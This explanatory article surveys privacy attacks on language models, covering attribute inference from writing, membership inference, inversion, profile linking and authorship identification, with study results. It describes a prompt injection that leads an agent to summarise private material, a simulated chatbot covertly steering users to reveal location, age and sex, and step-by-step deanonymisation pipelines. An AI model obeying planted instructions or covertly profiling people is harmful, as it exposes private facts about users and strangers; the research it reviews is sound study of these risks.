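# Contextual inference attacks and latent representation leakage in large language models

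## What can leak, from where, and to whom

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Chatbots and software agents run on such models, and people share medical worries, work documents and other people's messages with them. Private information can leak in two ways. The first is contextual inference, which means using clues in a text and general knowledge to work out a fact the text does not state. Language models make this easy to do at scale. The second is latent representation leakage. A latent representation is any vector of numbers that a model uses to encode text, and anyone who obtains one may be able to recover private information from it.

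Researchers have spent far more effort on a third kind of leak, in which a model reproduces its training data. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) reviewed 1,322 AI privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or cryptographic protection of chats.

### One sentence on its way through a model

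Most readers of the message "The ferry was late, so I missed the start of dialysis" would guess that the writer has kidney failure and lives across the water from the clinic, though the message states neither. They could be wrong, since a nurse might have written it.

A tokeniser first cuts the message into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The embedding layer replaces each number with a vector, and the model also encodes the token's position. At this point the vector for "ferry" does not depend on the words around it. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, often dozens. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the vector at each position, and a small network transforms the result. The vector that a layer computes for one token position is called a hidden state. By the later layers,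 the hidden state at "dialysis" can also carry traces of the ferry and the missed appointment, which makes hidden states useful to an attacker.

Attention also produces two vectors per token at every layer, a key and a value, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. Most systems store these in a key-value cache so the model doesn't have to reprocess the conversation at each step. After the last layer, an output head turns the final hidden state into logits, one score z for every entry in the vocabulary. The probability of token i is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j. The system picks a token, appends it and repeats until the reply is complete.

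The word "embedding" on its own usually means a single vector that represents a whole passage and is stored in a database for search, rather than the embedding layer's output.

None of this alters the model's weights, the fixed numbers that turn one layer's vectors into the next layer's. Those are set during training. Pretraining on a huge corpus, much of it from the web, stores general knowledge in the weights (what dialysis is for, where ferries run), along with some passages more or less intact. Fine-tuning adds the habits and contents of a smaller dataset, such as a hospital's notes. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that pretraining typically uses each item once while fine-tuning often makes several passes, so a single fine-tuning record affects the weights more. Alignment training, commonly on human judgements of replies, mostly changes which replies the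 model tends to give, but the weights also retain traces of the preference data.

### Where the fact was, and what the adversary sees

Leaks differ in where the private fact was beforehand and in what the adversary can see. The fact may have been in the training data, in the current context (the prompt, earlier turns, documents that the system fetched), or only in the outside world. The adversary may see the text of replies, the probabilities behind that text, internal vectors, or the weights. Black-box access means seeing only a model's outputs, while white-box access also includes its weights or internal states.

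If a fact was in the training data, an adversary who sees only text can keep prompting until the model prints it. Du and colleagues list full names, addresses and phone numbers among the details that models have leaked. An adversary who sees probabilities can also test whether a patient's record was in the training set, because an unusually high probability for the record suggests that it was. Access to the weights from before and after fine-tuning can expose more. Researchers have used the gradients between two such versions, meaning the direction in which the weights moved, to pick likely fine-tuning examples out of a large pool.

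Other adversaries target facts in the current context. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a prompt injection in which an attacker plants instructions in something an agent will read, and the agent then summarises private material. If a phone computes a model's first few layers and a server computes the rest, the server's operator receives hidden states and can try to rebuild the prompt from them.

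A language model can reveal facts about people who have never used one and whose writing was not in its training data. For example, an adversary can paste a stranger's forum posts into a chatbot and ask where the writer lives. An adversary with access to the model's hidden states could instead train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as the writer's age from those states. A model with web search can also collect information scattered across the web. Mireshghallah and Li show ChatGPT's deep research tool finding the name of someone's cat in a comment inside a web page's code, the sort of detail used in password-recovery questions.

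Defences tend to cover only one of these cases. Scrubbing the training data does not stop a stranger from using a model to infer personal details from someone's forum posts, and, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* notes, protection against memorisation does not help when a retrieval system returns documents to the wrong user.

### The attacks by name

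Verbatim memorisation is the natural point of comparison. The usual test counts a passage as memorised if the model reproduces it exactly when given a suitable opening, but this test can mislead. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) checked recited strings against a reference model with entirely different training data. Most strings flagged by the usual test contained no sensitive personal information and were predictable enough for the reference model to recite them too.

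*Membership inference* means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a game. A challenger draws a training set, then flips a coin to decide whether to pick a record from that set or draw a fresh one from the same population. The challenger trains the model on the set and gives the adversary both the model and the record. The adversary then guesses whether the record came from the training set. The adversary learns at most this one fact, and the model need not output any training text. Even so, the disclosure can be harmful. If everyone in the training set has HIV, learning that a person's record is in it reveals that they have HIV. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) places membership inference and the extraction of whole passages on a continuum, because memorisation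 contributes to both.

*Attribute inference* means guessing a property of a person, such as age, home city or illness, from data that does not state it. Older work uses the term more narrowly, as in Salem and colleagues' formal definition, where the adversary has part of a training record and uses the model to fill in the missing field. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) found that an adversary who already knows the population well can often fill in the field about as well without the model. A chatbot that infers attributes from forum posts should also be compared with guessing from population knowledge alone. If nine in ten members of a forum are men, guessing "male" is right 90% of the time without reading any posts. Unlike memorisation, attribute inference in the broader sense can succeed against a person who appears nowhere in the training data.

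*Property inference* attacks try to learn an aggregate fact about a training set, such as the share of patients with a disease. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) studies fine-tuned language models and includes the gender ratio of patients as one such property. An adversary can estimate this ratio by sampling many outputs and counting how often each gender appears, even if no output matches a real record.

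*Inversion* means reconstructing the input text from a representation or output that it produced. The text may be word-perfect, as with memorisation, but it comes from somebody's current prompt or stored document and need never have been in training. (The older term "model inversion" often refers to reconstructing training data, or typical members of a population, from a trained model.)

*Re-identification* links an anonymous or pseudonymous text or profile to a particular person or account. Attribute inference often supplies the clues, but these must still be matched to an identity. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, therefore split the task into profiling the writer and then matching the profile to a known identity.

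### Semantic privacy and its four stages

*SoK: Semantic Privacy in Large Language Models* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is the survey closest to this subject (SoK stands for "systematisation of knowledge"). It defines semantic privacy as the protection of "sensitive attributes that are not explicitly stated in the data" but that someone can infer from it, often with outside knowledge. One of its examples is a password that contains the date 2000-04-01. A model might never print the password but still write that its owner likes combinations of her birth year and a spring date, and a filter that searches for the exact password would miss this. This is inferential leakage, in which the output lets a reader infer an unstated private fact, whereas in direct leakage the output states the fact outright or in paraphrase.

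Ma and colleagues cover four attacks: membership inference, attribute inference, model inversion and backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training). They place these along four stages: input processing, pretraining, fine-tuning and alignment.

Their attack list is useful, but its stages mix phases of training with parts of the model that run on every use. They place tokenisation and the embedding layer under input processing, the attention layers under pretraining, output heads under fine-tuning, and the generation of replies under alignment. So when their comparison assigns membership inference to the alignment stage, a reader cannot tell whether alignment training caused the leak or whether the adversary merely observed it in the reply. The record itself probably entered the weights much earlier. They also classify an attack that steals users' prompts by timing a shared cache as attribute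 inference, though it recovers the input itself.

A model's weights change during pretraining, fine-tuning and alignment. Once the weights are fixed, a text passes through tokens, hidden states, caches and logits. A leak can be classified by both training stage and processing step, and a defence may act on only one of them.

### When an inference breaks a norm

An accurate inference can be harmless, as most of a doctor's are. Much of the literature distinguishes harmless inferences from harmful ones using contextual integrity, the theory Nissenbaum (2004) set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. The theory defines privacy as information flowing according to the norms of its setting. A full description of a flow must include the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it passes, such as consent or confidentiality.

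Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, applies contextual integrity to inferences. The American retailer Target analysed purchases to work out which customers were pregnant. Shoppers accept that a shop has their purchase history but do not expect it to learn of a pregnancy, so the inference breaks a norm even though the shop held every input legitimately. A physician who infers a high risk of heart disease from a patient's blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking breaks no norm, because the patient came for that purpose and medical confidentiality covers the result. Both inferences combine innocuous data to learn about someone's health, but they differ in who receives the result and under what conditions.

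This is a problem for laws that protect a list of sensitive data types, because those lists don't include vitamins and toiletries. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, acknowledge the problem but dispute the conclusion that AI can infer "everything from everything" and that data types no longer matter. They argue that many impressive accuracy figures come from reducing a complicated trait to whatever data and labels were convenient.

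Language-model researchers often cite the theory of contextual integrity but use only part of it. *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (2025) found that none of the works it examined mentioned the theory's procedure for judging whether a norm is legitimate. They relied instead on laws, policies or collective preferences. Researchers also often ignore context when they design privacy tools. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 papers on protecting prompts and found that over three-quarters proposed a method meant to cover every use of a chatbot.

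### Measuring an attack

*Advantage* is an attack's true-positive rate (the share of members it flags) minus its false-positive rate (the share of non-members it flags). An advantage of zero means the adversary has learned nothing. In the coin-flip game, advantage equals twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one, so 75% accuracy gives an advantage of 0.5.

For attributes, researchers usually report *top-k accuracy*, the share of cases in which the right answer is among the first k guesses. *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites a test on Reddit comments in which GPT-4 reached 84% for k = 1 and 95.1% for k = 3. Such figures depend on how many answers are possible, since three guesses will always include the right answer if there are only two options.

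Re-identification needs measures that allow the adversary to abstain. Precision is the share of the adversary's named matches that are right, and recall is the share of all targets that the adversary correctly names. In one experiment by Lermen and colleagues, an AI agent tried to identify 338 users of the forum Hacker News from profiles without direct identifiers. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, which is 67% recall (226/338) at 90% precision (226/251).

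Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of candidates who really are members or really have a match. If p is that share, then

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. Imagine an adversary with a list of 10,000 local residents, 100 of whom are in a clinic's training data. An attack that catches 60% of members and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else yields 60 correct accusations and 495 false ones. On a test set split evenly between members and non-members, the same attack looks excellent. Attack B in the table catches fewer people and almost never errs.

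| | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Advantage | Precision, half are members | Precision, 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 60% | 5% | 0.55 | 92% | 11% |
| Attack B | 20% | 0.01% | 0.20 | over 99% | 95% |

Attack B has well under half the advantage of Attack A, and it is the one that the clinic's patients should worry about.

According to *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024), papers on membership inference have, with rare exceptions, reported results on test sets split evenly between members and non-members. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2020) was among the exceptions. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) required 95% precision when one candidate in ten is a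 member, along with several other conditions, and judged the well-known attacks to be weak threats. Their review covers classifiers, so it does not establish whether the attacks are also weak against language models.

Re-identification has the same problem. In most of their experiments, Lermen and colleagues assume that everyone they look for has a match in the candidate pool, which they acknowledge is the best case for the attacker. Someone trying to unmask a single anonymous account usually can't be sure that a match exists.

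## Inferring personal attributes from what someone writes

An attribute inference attack on text starts with something a person wrote, t, and picks the value a of an attribute that is most probable given the text:

â = argmax_a p(a | t)

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, describe the same attack across many users. The attacker tries to infer as many attribute values correctly as possible and can change the prompt but not the model's weights. If every correct value counts equally, the best strategy is to pick the most probable value each time.

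By Bayes' rule, the probability that the writer of text t has attribute a, p(a | t), is proportional to p(t | a) × p(a). The prior, p(a), is how common the attribute is, and p(t | a) is how likely people with that attribute are to write such a text. In an invented example, one forum user in 1,000 lives in a certain city, so the odds that a given user lives there are 1 to 999. The user never names the city but mentions a nickname for a tram line that residents are 200 times as likely to mention as other people. This raises the odds to 200 to 999, a probability of about 17%. The user then complains about a street closure, which residents are 30 times as likely to bring up, and the odds rise to 6,000 to 999, or about 86%.

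Multiplying the clues like this assumes that they are independent among residents and among everyone else, and an attacker who ignores overlaps between them will be too confident. For example, the outsiders who know the nickname might mostly be former residents who still follow the local news. Then, among people who know the nickname, residents might be only 3 times as likely as outsiders to mention the closure, and the probability would reach just 38%.

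### Why an ordinary language model can do this

The next word in a text often depends on who is writing. A post about commuting in Melbourne is more likely than most to mention a Melbourne suburb, so a model predicts better if it picks up signs of the writer's location, age or occupation. Many passages in the training text also contain both a clue and the fact it points to. An attacker can therefore simply ask the model to infer personal attributes from someone's writing, and safety training rarely stops the request because it looks harmless.

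*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a comment about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, which is known for this manoeuvre.

Older tools for profiling authors needed labelled examples for every attribute. Staab and colleagues tested GPT-4, with no extra training, on tweets from a 2018 author-profiling competition, half of them by women and half by men. It identified the author's gender correctly 90.2% of the time. The best competition entry, a model trained on 3,000 labelled authors, had reached 82.2%, though on a different sample. Staab and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to fill in missing fields in US census records. For place of birth, income and sex, it came close to classifiers trained on about 100,000 such records, which suggests it had learned reasonable priors in pretraining.

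### The Reddit experiment of 2023

For their main experiment, Staab and colleagues collected 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They took comments only from 381 forums where people were likely to reveal something about themselves. The eight attributes to infer were age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status.

Two of the researchers read the profiles and labelled whatever personal attributes they could infer, rating each label from 1 to 5 for certainty and for difficulty. They could see which forum each comment came from and, in the harder cases, search the web. The models had neither the forum names nor web access. The main test used the 1,066 labels with a certainty of at least 3.

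GPT-4 did best of the nine models. Its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. This appears to be the test behind the slightly lower figures in the survey by Chen, Zhou and colleagues. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. It was 86.2% for location, which the model had to guess without a list of options. Accuracy also increased with model size, from 51% for the smallest Llama-2 model to 66% for the largest.

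The labelling took 112 hours of human work, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 processed the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20, making it roughly 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. The time comparison slightly overstates GPT-4's speed advantage because it compares total hours of human labour with eight requests running in parallel, but an attacker would run requests in parallel too.

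The accuracy figures cover only attributes that a human had already inferred. The 520 profiles had eight attributes each, or 4,160 in total, and the researchers labelled about a quarter of these with enough certainty to use. So 85.5% is not the chance that GPT-4 can infer a random Reddit user's income or birthplace.

An attacker can also draw out clues through conversation. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot that talks pleasantly while steering the conversation towards the user's location, age and sex. They considered it unethical to test this on real people, so GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, with the users instructed not to reveal those facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed correctly 59.2% of the time.

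### A dataset that researchers could share

Staab and colleagues kept the Reddit dataset private because publishing it would have exposed the people in it. This left other researchers with no common test. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduced a substitute called SynthPAI.

GPT-4 generated 300 fictional profiles, each with a writing style to match. Language-model agents then wrote 7,823 comments as these characters in 103 simulated Reddit threads, with instructions to hint at the profile without stating its contents. GPT-4 tagged the attributes that a reader could infer, a human reviewed the tags, and the team kept only those that matched the original profile. When 40 people tried to tell the comments from real ones, they were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance.

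GPT-4 was again the most accurate, this time among 18 models, at 76%. Scores were about ten points lower than on the real profiles, but the models ranked in the same order. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the fact that real people sometimes state their age or city outright, which the agents were told not to do. SynthPAI has become the standard test partly for lack of alternatives. *Beyond PII* (2025), a study of how well people can estimate what a model will infer about them, used it because collecting real conversations along with their authors' attributes would have invaded people's privacy. But SynthPAI is an imperfect substitute for real data. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that its users have posted less than real Reddit users and their posts are much shorter.

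### Attacks in 2026

Putting someone's posts in a prompt and asking for their personal attributes still performs well. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) compared this simple prompt with two more elaborate systems, all running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They tested AutoProfiler, the agent system from *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, and their own GraphProfiler, which turns a user's posts into a network of linked facts and cites the posts behind each guess. On SynthPAI, the simple prompt scored 88.7%, AutoProfiler 88.3% and GraphProfiler 86.7%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 76% from 2024, partly because Khan and colleagues also accept correct but broader answers, such as the right country instead of the right city.

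They then tried to infer only age and sex for 208 real Reddit users, who had written 93,591 comments in total. The simple prompt was 92.1% accurate, even though it failed on seven users whose histories were too long for the model. GraphProfiler processed every user and was 84.6% accurate. AutoProfiler failed on nearly a third of the users and was 57% accurate. Weaker models do worse at the basic task, and Yan and colleagues report around 50% accuracy for open models on text not altered to block inference.

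With web search, the attacker doesn't need to collect the text first. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent that starts from a person's full name and affiliation, so it doesn't have to identify an anonymous writer. It searches, reads the promising pages, updates a list of facts and chooses its next searches to fill the gaps. They tested it on 30 computer scientists who had consented. Running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found an average of 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct, in about 21 minutes for less than $3. With GPT-4o, it found 70 facts in about five minutes with similar accuracy. Human experts averaged 15 facts in 18 minutes and made no errors.

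Many of those facts, such as a prize or an old job, were published somewhere, so 93% is not an accuracy rate for inference. Some facts did have to be inferred. In one volunteer's social media posts, the agent noticed weekday visits to cafés near an office in one city, weekend posts from another city, and regular meals at expensive restaurants. It worked out the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth, all of which the volunteer confirmed.

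Models can also infer personal attributes from images and voices. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on photographs and reports that open audio models identified a speaker's gender from a recording 93% of the time on average.

### Is the model just repeating what people disclosed?

A model that saw the comments during training might be recalling them instead of inferring anything. Staab and colleagues checked this by giving models the opening of each of 720 longer comments and asking for the rest. The close matches were text such as famous jokes and web addresses, so memorisation is unlikely to explain GPT-4's score. The researchers couldn't run the check on Anthropic's Claude models.

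A more serious worry is that the writer may have stated the fact outright. This often happened on the Reddit profiles, where about a quarter of the labels (311 of 1,184) had the lowest difficulty grade, which covers cases such as a writer who mentions being an entrepreneur. As a control, Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser that masks places, ages, dates, organisations and similar details, then tested GPT-4 again. Its accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. Across the five attributes that the tool covers, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the easiest labels, but only from 77.9% to 64.2% on those at the middle grade.

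They also stress that masking hardly helped at the highest difficulty grade, where accuracy fell from 69.2% to 61.5%. But their counts imply that this grade had only 13 labels, so the drop is one correct answer.

Khan and colleagues ran a stricter version on the 208 real users. Before any attack began, they deleted comments flagged as stating the writer's age or sex, and the simple prompt still reached 92.1%. The filter may have missed some disclosures, but these seem unlikely to account for most of the result.

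In another test, they took 30 users GraphProfiler had been right about and deleted the posts it had cited, typically around 3% of a user's history. Its success rate fell from 100% to 73.3%, compared with 88.3% when they deleted the same number of random posts. This suggests the cited posts mattered, though some of both drops is probably noise, since the test started with only successes. In most cases, GraphProfiler could still infer the attribute from the remaining posts.

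### Is it guessing from base rates and stereotypes?

To rule out base rates as the explanation for a model's accuracy, researchers can compare the model with guessing from population knowledge alone, or use a test set in which every answer is equally common. GPT-4 scored 90.2% on the gender-balanced tweets, where a base-rate guess would get 50%. Base rates also can't explain 86% accuracy on location, because people live in so many places. It is less clear whether they explain accuracy on attributes with few options, such as income band. Staab and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a baseline that always gives the most common answer, but they did this on the census records and not on the Reddit profiles. For voices, Wang and colleagues used an empty recording as a control, asking the same questions about it to see which answers the models tend to give.

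Stereotypes are harder to rule out. In the Bayesian calculation, p(t | a) is a generalisation about how a group of people write, so in a sense every attack of this kind uses stereotypes. They can make an attack accurate on average but wrong about people who write unlike their group. SynthPAI can't show how far an attack relies on stereotypes, because a language model generated its comments based on how a person with each profile would probably write. A model that infers attributes from those comments may only be recovering the other model's stereotypes.

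Text by real people who defy expectations would help. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, used three handwritten exam answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" A 17-year-old boy wrote a formal, hedged answer, a 28-year-old woman listed the comforts of her life, and a 45-year-old man joked about hockey tickets. Six models had to match the answers to the three writers, which random guessing gets right a third of the time. In a separate condition, they had to estimate the writers' ages with no options to choose from.

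| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence when matching | Teenager's age within three years, no options given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0% |

GPT-4o, which got nearly nine in ten attributes right on SynthPAI, did no better than chance here but reported very high confidence. It usually attributed the teenager's answer to the 28-year-old woman. Three short texts on one topic are too few to show how often this happens, and Lee doesn't claim otherwise. The texts were also chosen to mislead, and a few sentences about happiness contain little evidence of anyone's age. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 should therefore have reported low confidence, but they did not.

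Other researchers have tested what models do when there is no real evidence. *DAIQ* (2025) asks them to guess who wrote a question that contains no demographic information, where the right response is to abstain. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) studied conversations in which users never mentioned their background. The models mostly made no open assumptions about the user when the content was neutral, but this changed when it was stereotypical. A probe on the hidden states of Google's Gemma model classified users as Asian in 98.8% of conversations containing stereotypes about Asian people, compared with 7.4% of those without.

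So base rates don't explain the headline results, but stereotypes probably explain some of them. Inferences based on stereotypes still harm people, because they expose private facts about those whose writing fits the stereotype and may produce confident but false profiles of others.

### Are the labels true?

The Reddit labels were the researchers' own guesses. A second researcher relabelled about a quarter of the dataset and agreed with the first on 222 of 246 attributes, but they could have agreed on wrong answers. In SynthPAI, where each profile has a known answer, human labels were correct 83% of the time. If the Reddit labels were equally accurate, GPT-4's 85.5% agreement with them would be consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 68.5% to 97.5%.

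Studies can avoid relying on a reader's judgement by taking personal facts from other sources. *SPARC* (2026), which extends this research to transcribed speech, describes RedDust, a dataset that labels over 300,000 Reddit users from statements they made about themselves. Khan and colleagues took age and sex from the tags that users display beside their names, and kept only users whose tags stayed consistent. Lee used recorded ages. In a second study by Chen and colleagues, 30 volunteers from varied backgrounds checked the agent's findings about themselves and judged 92% of the facts correct.

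The test on tagged Reddit users is the best single answer to both this objection and the one about disclosure, because the users supplied their own labels and their explicit statements were removed. But it covers only age and sex. None of these tests asked anonymous writers whether the income or home city inferred for them was correct.

### Which inferences people accept

Chen and colleagues asked 60 people how they would feel about a stranger assembling a profile of them. Participants rated conclusions drawn from several sources as more invasive than single facts, but were split on whether investigating someone's public information invades their privacy at all.

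Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their chat histories. Each person rated about a dozen inferences. They picked half of these themselves, and the software chose the other half for being especially sensitive. The 215 inferences rated in total covered topics such as relationships, goals and personality.

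Participants were mostly curious. Their comfort averaged 4 out of 5, and they judged 77% of the inferences accurate. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for the 23 inferences that participants found both intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.2 for intrusive inferences they had expected. One woman said "Oh, my God, it knows" when she read that she might be socially isolated.

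People did not welcome every accurate inference. Of the 166 they called accurate, they thought 23 were of no use for the system to know. Some said that they used ChatGPT for work and saw no reason for it to draw conclusions about their family. Others objected to accurate inferences about gender identity or unpublished research. People found another 22 inferences both wrong and uncomfortable, including one that treated details from a job advert the user had pasted in as facts about the user.

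Participants' comfort depended heavily on who used the inference, as contextual integrity would predict. Comfort averaged 3.75 when the AI company used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside apps acted on it. Participants explained that they had made a bargain with the company and no one else. The sample was small and keen on AI, and participants were reacting to a service they had chosen to use, which is very different from learning that a stranger has run their old forum posts through a model.

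## Identifying the author or subject of a text

Inferring that an anonymous forum user is a nurse in her forties who lives in Leeds is a first step towards finding her name. The attacker's next step depends on what they start with. An attacker with two sets of profiles can try to link accounts that belong to the same person. One with a single unsigned text can ask a model to name the author from style and content alone. One who already has a name can have an AI agent compile a dossier on that person.

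### Linking two profiles

Sweeney showed that zip code, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of the US population. Narayanan and Shmatikov linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb using a handful of film preferences. Both results depend on structured data, in which every person's record has the same fields. Lermen and colleagues used language models to extend this kind of identification to forum posts, which have no such fields.

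In the extract stage of their attack, a model reads an account's posts and summarises whatever might identify the owner, such as jobs, places and interests. The search stage turns each summary into an embedding and retrieves the candidates whose embeddings are most similar. This cuts thousands of accounts down to a shortlist of 15 or 100, but the right person is often not at the top. In the verify stage (the researchers call it "reason"), a model compares the shortlisted candidates and picks the most likely one. In two of the three experiments, a stronger model then checks that match in detail. Finally, the attacker ranks the matches by confidence and discards those below a threshold, which can be raised to reduce wrong links at the expense of missing more people.

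Testing such an attack is awkward, because people who want to stay anonymous don't supply the right answer. Lermen and colleagues built three datasets in which they knew it:

- They took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, removed the names and links from the Hacker News side, and looked for the matching accounts among about 89,000.
- They split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users who discuss films, with posts from the largest film forum on one side and posts from five smaller ones on the other.
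- They split 5,000 Reddit users' histories in time, dropped a year from the middle, and tried to match each earlier half to the right later half among 10,000 candidates.

The best result was 68% recall at 90% precision. For every 1,000 people with a true match, that means about 680 correct links, about 76 wrong ones, and no answer for the rest. An adaptation of the Netflix attack identified almost nobody at the same precision.

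On the LinkedIn task, the attack reached this level with 1,000 candidates. With all 89,000, recall fell to 55%, a modest drop for a pool 89 times as large. Most of the attack's success came from the verify stage, which raised recall at 99% precision from 4.4% with embedding search alone to 45.1%. The attack did much worse on the film forums, where it could use only people's film reviews, with 8.5% recall at 90% precision. Recall there ranged from 3.1% for people who had mentioned just one film on both sides to 48.1% for those with at least ten films in common.

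These figures probably overstate the danger to careful users. People who link to their LinkedIn page from Hacker News aren't hiding their identity, and two halves of one Reddit account are more alike than a main account and a secret one. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both biases, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real targets even if recall does not. Even so, precision would fall if many targets had no match. Suppose the attacker in the example above adds 9,000 people who have no second account and wrongly links 7.6% of them, the same rate as before. That would add 684 wrong links, and fewer than half of all links would then be correct.

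An attacker can also link anonymous texts to each other. The method in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (2026) picks out anonymous peer reviews by the same author from pools of thousands, at rates well above chance. The attacker still has to identify that author.

### Naming the author from one text

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples, so they had to rely on what training had stored in their weights. The 18,677 texts were either private or newer than the models' training data, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them along with their authors' names.

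Most of the texts were 15,136 peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference that never published its reviews or disclosed who wrote them. One of the researchers, who had co-chaired the conference's programme, ran this part alone. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, did so for 49%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon for 38%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 22%, and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%.

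Giving the model a list of candidate reviewers helps it identify who wrote a review. When Desai and colleagues added the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers to the prompt, Fable 5.2 reached 76% accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews. Earlier evidence on peer review came from easier tests. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), the older model Qwen2.5-72B used a paper's title and abstract to pick the correct author from five candidates 42% of the time. People were right 11% of the time, which is below the 20% expected from random guessing, so the human result is a poor baseline.

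Fable 5.2 correctly identified the username behind 31% of 1,258 Reddit comments. It was right for 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, 13% for those with 1 to 50 posts, and 2% for those with none. An attacker who gets a username may still have to link the account to a person.

Average accuracy understates the risk to people the model recognises, because an attacker can ignore low-confidence answers. On the texts from public sources, Fable 5.2 reported at least 25% confidence in about a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right.

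Both the content and the style of a text can identify its author. Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers and asked Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who work on each paper's topic. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time when given five keywords, and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and required to name an author, it was right 76% of the time. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 80% of public peer reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, and in 17% of the others.

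### Whom a model can recognise

A model without a search tool can hardly give a name that it didn't learn in training, and it is unlikely to choose that name unless training also linked it to something in the text. Suppose a programmer has posted hundreds of comments under one username. If the training data includes those comments beside the username, learning what this user writes about and how helps the model predict them. The model can then produce the username when given a new comment by the same person. It can't identify someone this way if their writing never appeared under their name.

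Outsiders can't inspect these models' training data, so Desai and colleagues asked the models to rate how familiar they were with each name, from 0 to 3, without showing them the text. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 76% of ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and for none of those by people it rated 0. Opus 5.5 also identified Reddit accounts it rated as familiar more often than other accounts that were about equally active (17% to 56%, depending on activity, versus at most 14%).

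They also asked Opus 5.5 to imitate Reddit users, giving it only a username and a forum, and then to guess whom each imitation was meant to sound like. It named the intended user for 45% of the accounts it both knew and had identified from real comments, and for none of the 149 accounts it neither knew nor had identified. These results don't prove that exposure causes recognition, since prolific people may also write more distinctively, but it is hard to see how a model could get from one comment to an obscure username without exposure.

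The ICML reviewers were therefore nearly ideal targets. Machine-learning researchers publish a lot under their own names, and the models had years of their later work to learn from. The 55% figure is weak evidence about patients on a health forum, people who rarely post, or anyone with a new account. Fable 5.2 named the author of only 4% of recent short stories and novel excerpts by writers with no profile on the book site Goodreads.

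In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, a journalist describes how Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from unpublished drafts, including text from high school. In *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, Mills reports that Claude couldn't identify him even from a full published blog post, although he has blogged under his own name for years.

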